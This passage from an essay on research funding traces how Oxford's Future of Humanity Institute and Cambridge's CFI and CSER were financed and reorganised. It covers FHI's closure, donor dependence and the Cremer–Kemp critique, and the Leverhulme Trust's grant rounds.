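Oxford has said little about why it closed the institute. In a statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it called the closure a "difficult decision" and said that other researchers at Oxford would probably continue the work. It answered Ough's detailed questions by saying that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the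 email had played no part. Oxford hasn't contradicted him. His account fits the record of the previous four years, but the university has never explained why it couldn't find that capacity for an institute whose donors were willing to pay for administrators.

### CFI after its first grant

CFI's ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust ended in October 2026, counting from the centre's opening. Neither the Trust nor the university appears to have published an exact end date, and the Trust may have allowed extra time because of the pandemic. CFI's *About the project* still describes the centre as funded by the Trust.

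No single grant of similar size seems to have replaced the Leverhulme grant, but CFI has built up several smaller sources of support. In early 2023 it advertised for someone to direct its "expanding teaching programmes", which then included two master's degrees and plans for a PhD. Students pay fees, and a university is more likely to keep a centre that teaches. CFI has also received project grants, including one from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project on how different cultures imagine AI, according to the University of Cambridge. The centre also uses a University of Cambridge fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, to invite donors and companies to become partners.

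The biggest change came in November 2023, when Cambridge put CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *About*). Stephen Cave, CFI's first executive director, became director of the institute (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023). The institute has since recruited six assistant professors, two for each centre. Cambridge normally makes such posts permanent after a probationary period. If it does so here, the university will be paying for some of the work that Leverhulme first funded.

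CFI's research has shifted towards present-day concerns. Its first projects included value alignment and whether machines could be persons. Its current list still includes consciousness and the nature of intelligence, but also feminist AI, injustice that AI makes worse, democracy and the natural environment. Of its two new assistant professors, Dorian Peters designs technology for health and wellbeing, and Lucius Caviola studies the social effects of AI and the psychology of moral decisions. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh promised on the Future of Life Institute's website that the long-term safety of AI would be at the centre's core, but it might now be hard to pick out among the centre's subjects.

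Progress in AI has since brought the older question back. In October 2025 CFI and King's College held a conference on what should follow Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. According to King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests*, machines could now pass that test, and what computers would be able to do next year or in 20 years had become an "urgent" question. The organisers made recent progress the reason for the conference, whereas in the 2015 announcement only Zoubin Ghahramani had argued from it, in a few sentences.

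CFI has also lost Oxford as a partner. Its 2023 advertisement still listed Oxford alongside Imperial and Berkeley, but its website no longer lists Oxford. The obvious explanation is the closure of FHI, whose director had led the Oxford spoke.

### CSER since 2019

CSER continued to raise money from both foundations and individual donors. By early 2020 the Templeton World Charity Foundation was funding a second project, A Science of Global Risk, for which CSER had recruited three people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CSER more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. The fund mainly distributes money from CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had first given to the centre ten years earlier.

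The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended a grant of $1 million. FLI's *University of Cambridge* says that its support paid for a five-year director's post, and that CSER could not have recruited a director otherwise. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been running the centre as interim director. *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly* announced that Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would take over in July 2023. Cambridge in America's *Carl Feinberg*, a later profile of another donor, describes Connelly as CSER's former director, so he left before the five years were up.

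Feinberg explained that he had become "increasingly concerned about the risks to civilization" and saw a chance to do something about them, "however modestly". He also admired Martin Rees. He didn't single out AI, although it was by then a fashionable risk to fund.

Research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is still broad. Of its two new assistant professors, Charlotte Hammer works on infectious disease and Alexandru Marcoci on AI's effects on social and democratic institutions. The Centre for Science and Policy lists at least ten CSER members, compared with the eight researchers Ó hÉigeartaigh counted in 2016. At a panel for CSER's tenth anniversary in 2021, Tallinn recalled that the field had lacked money, talent and a good reputation when he and Price met. According to CSER's account, he thought money and reputation had improved but the field still needed more "research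 muscle".

### Do a few donors set the agenda?

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential-risk research. They argued that researchers had tied the study of human extinction to a set of values they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism with the moral views that the best future has the most total wellbeing and that the far future matters more than almost anything else. Because most people don't hold these views, Cremer and Kemp objected to a small group using them to decide which risks humanity should take. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of what would make a future good, and they wanted the public to have more say.

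In a forum post that accompanied the paper, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned her and her co-author that they might lose grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised leading figures in effective altruism. She urged organisations to depend less on those funders and on technology billionaires. Researchers who believe that one funder pays for most jobs in their field may avoid annoying it even if it never threatens anyone.

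Cremer acknowledged that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, and their own careers are some evidence against it. The Centre for Science and Policy's list includes both Kemp and Hammer, who joined as an assistant professor after the new institute opened, so Kemp was still at CSER at least two years later. Open Philanthropy had also published several doubts about FHI while funding it, so sharing FHI's outlook did not stop it from criticising the centre. The centres had tried other funders first. CSER spent its early years applying to research councils, which ranked its proposals highly but rejected them. Without sympathetic donors, the field might not have existed.

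The charge fits some of the three centres much better than others. For FHI, the table covers the large awards from 2015 to 2018; for CSER, the grants listed in Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2015 CV; and for CFI, the core grant. "Sympathetic donors" are those who already worried about existential risk, here Open Philanthropy and the donors behind FLI's programme.

| Centre | Awards counted | Largest funder | Share from sympathetic donors |
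|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | £13.7m | Open Philanthropy | 89% |
| CSER | £3.4m–£3.9m | Templeton | 15–46% |
| CFI | £10m | Leverhulme Trust | 0% |

CSER's range is wide because Oxford shared the FLI grant and because £0.8 million came from several sources, some of which may have been sympathetic. FHI's figure leaves out smaller academic grants and counts only what Open Philanthropy had committed by January 2021. Even so, Open Philanthropy supplied about 80 per cent of FHI's total.

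FHI was therefore as dependent as Cremer and Kemp feared, though its main donor had surprisingly little power over its fate. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but FHI's staff told Ough that the request was badly received. CSER was less dependent overall, but FLI funded its most important post. Tallinn had called CSER's subjects other than AI "gateway drugs", but he has not turned it into a centre mainly about AI.

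CFI looks least open to the charge, although a sympathetic donor contributed indirectly, because Tallinn's early gift had helped to pay for CSER, where Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the Leverhulme bid. It is also now seeking partners who "share our mission to advance AI as a force for good", which could make it more dependent on like-minded donors than it was in its first ten years.

These shares don't settle the question, because a list of grants doesn't show which papers researchers decided not to write. Donors who agree with one another also tend to run into trouble at the same time. In the summer of 2022 some FHI staff were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried planned to give large sums for work on the long-term future. His company collapsed that autumn, and the fraud damaged the reputation of the whole movement.

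### What ten years of secure money bought

Inflation reduced the value of the Leverhulme grant each year. British consumer prices rose by more than a third between late 2016 and late 2025, so £1 million in the tenth year was worth less than £750,000 at first-year prices. If the Trust made no adjustment, CFI lost about a quarter of its annual spending power.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped above all that the grant would let people expect lasting careers. By 2023 former CFI staff had posts, some of them permanent, at Toronto, Glasgow, Oxford and the London School of Economics, according to a job advertisement from the centre, which doesn't include the number of people who left the subject. The advertised post was half-time and for three years "in the first instance". Many of CFI's staff therefore lacked secure jobs for most of the decade, even though the centre's funding was secure. The new assistant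 professorships are closer to what Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted.

The length of CFI's grant was probably more useful to the centre than its size. When ChatGPT made AI a subject for every university, CFI already had researchers, degree programmes and about four years of its grant left, so Cambridge could build an institute around it. Sandberg concluded similarly from FHI's experience that long-term funding with few restrictions on subject is worth more than "big funding".

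FHI's largest award met only part of that description. It was worth up to £13.4 million over three years, so FHI had to recruit quickly to use it, and each new appointment made more work for an already reluctant faculty. Spread over ten years, the same sum would have come to about £1.3 million a year, not much more than FHI was spending in 2017. This might not have saved the institute, since the freeze would have stopped a slower expansion too, but it would have given both sides more time to adjust. An independent organisation could have avoided dealing with the faculty, but it would not have had the Oxford name, which helped FHI attract researchers and respect.

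### The Leverhulme Trust's later rounds

The Trust avoids some of this trouble by making universities commit themselves before they receive anything, which gives a department that resents a centre a chance to object at the start. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) warns its academics that a centre can cost the host a significant amount. Under the earlier rules, which Glasgow expects the Trust to keep, the grant pays for replacement teaching to cover up to a third of the leaders' time over three years. A director will need much more time than that over ten years, and the university has to provide it.

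The Trust has continued to let applicants choose their subjects, though it has sometimes hinted at the disciplines it wanted. According to Bournemouth University, the Trust repeated for the 2021 round its earlier wish for bids that "authentically" included the humanities and social sciences. It did not require this, and a bid led by scientists could still win. Research Professional News reported that the fourth round, in 2024, had no thematic restrictions and again offered up to £10 million over ten years.

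The next competition marks the Trust's centenary and opens in February 2027, with outline proposals due in June. The Trust has confirmed that it doesn't intend to restrict disciplines, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*. It still wants approaches that "may establish or reshape a field of study", as the University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) reports. Each university may again lead only one bid. Bath will shortlist up to three teams before choosing one, and requires every team to draw on at least three of its four faculties and schools. Glasgow's deadline for internal applications was 3 December 2026.

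A centre on AI could compete, but it would be harder to present as new than CFI was in 2015, especially if the Trust keeps its rule against duplicating existing work. In its instructions for the centenary round, Glasgow mentions AI only as a writing tool and forbids applicants to use it to produce an entire application without human involvement.
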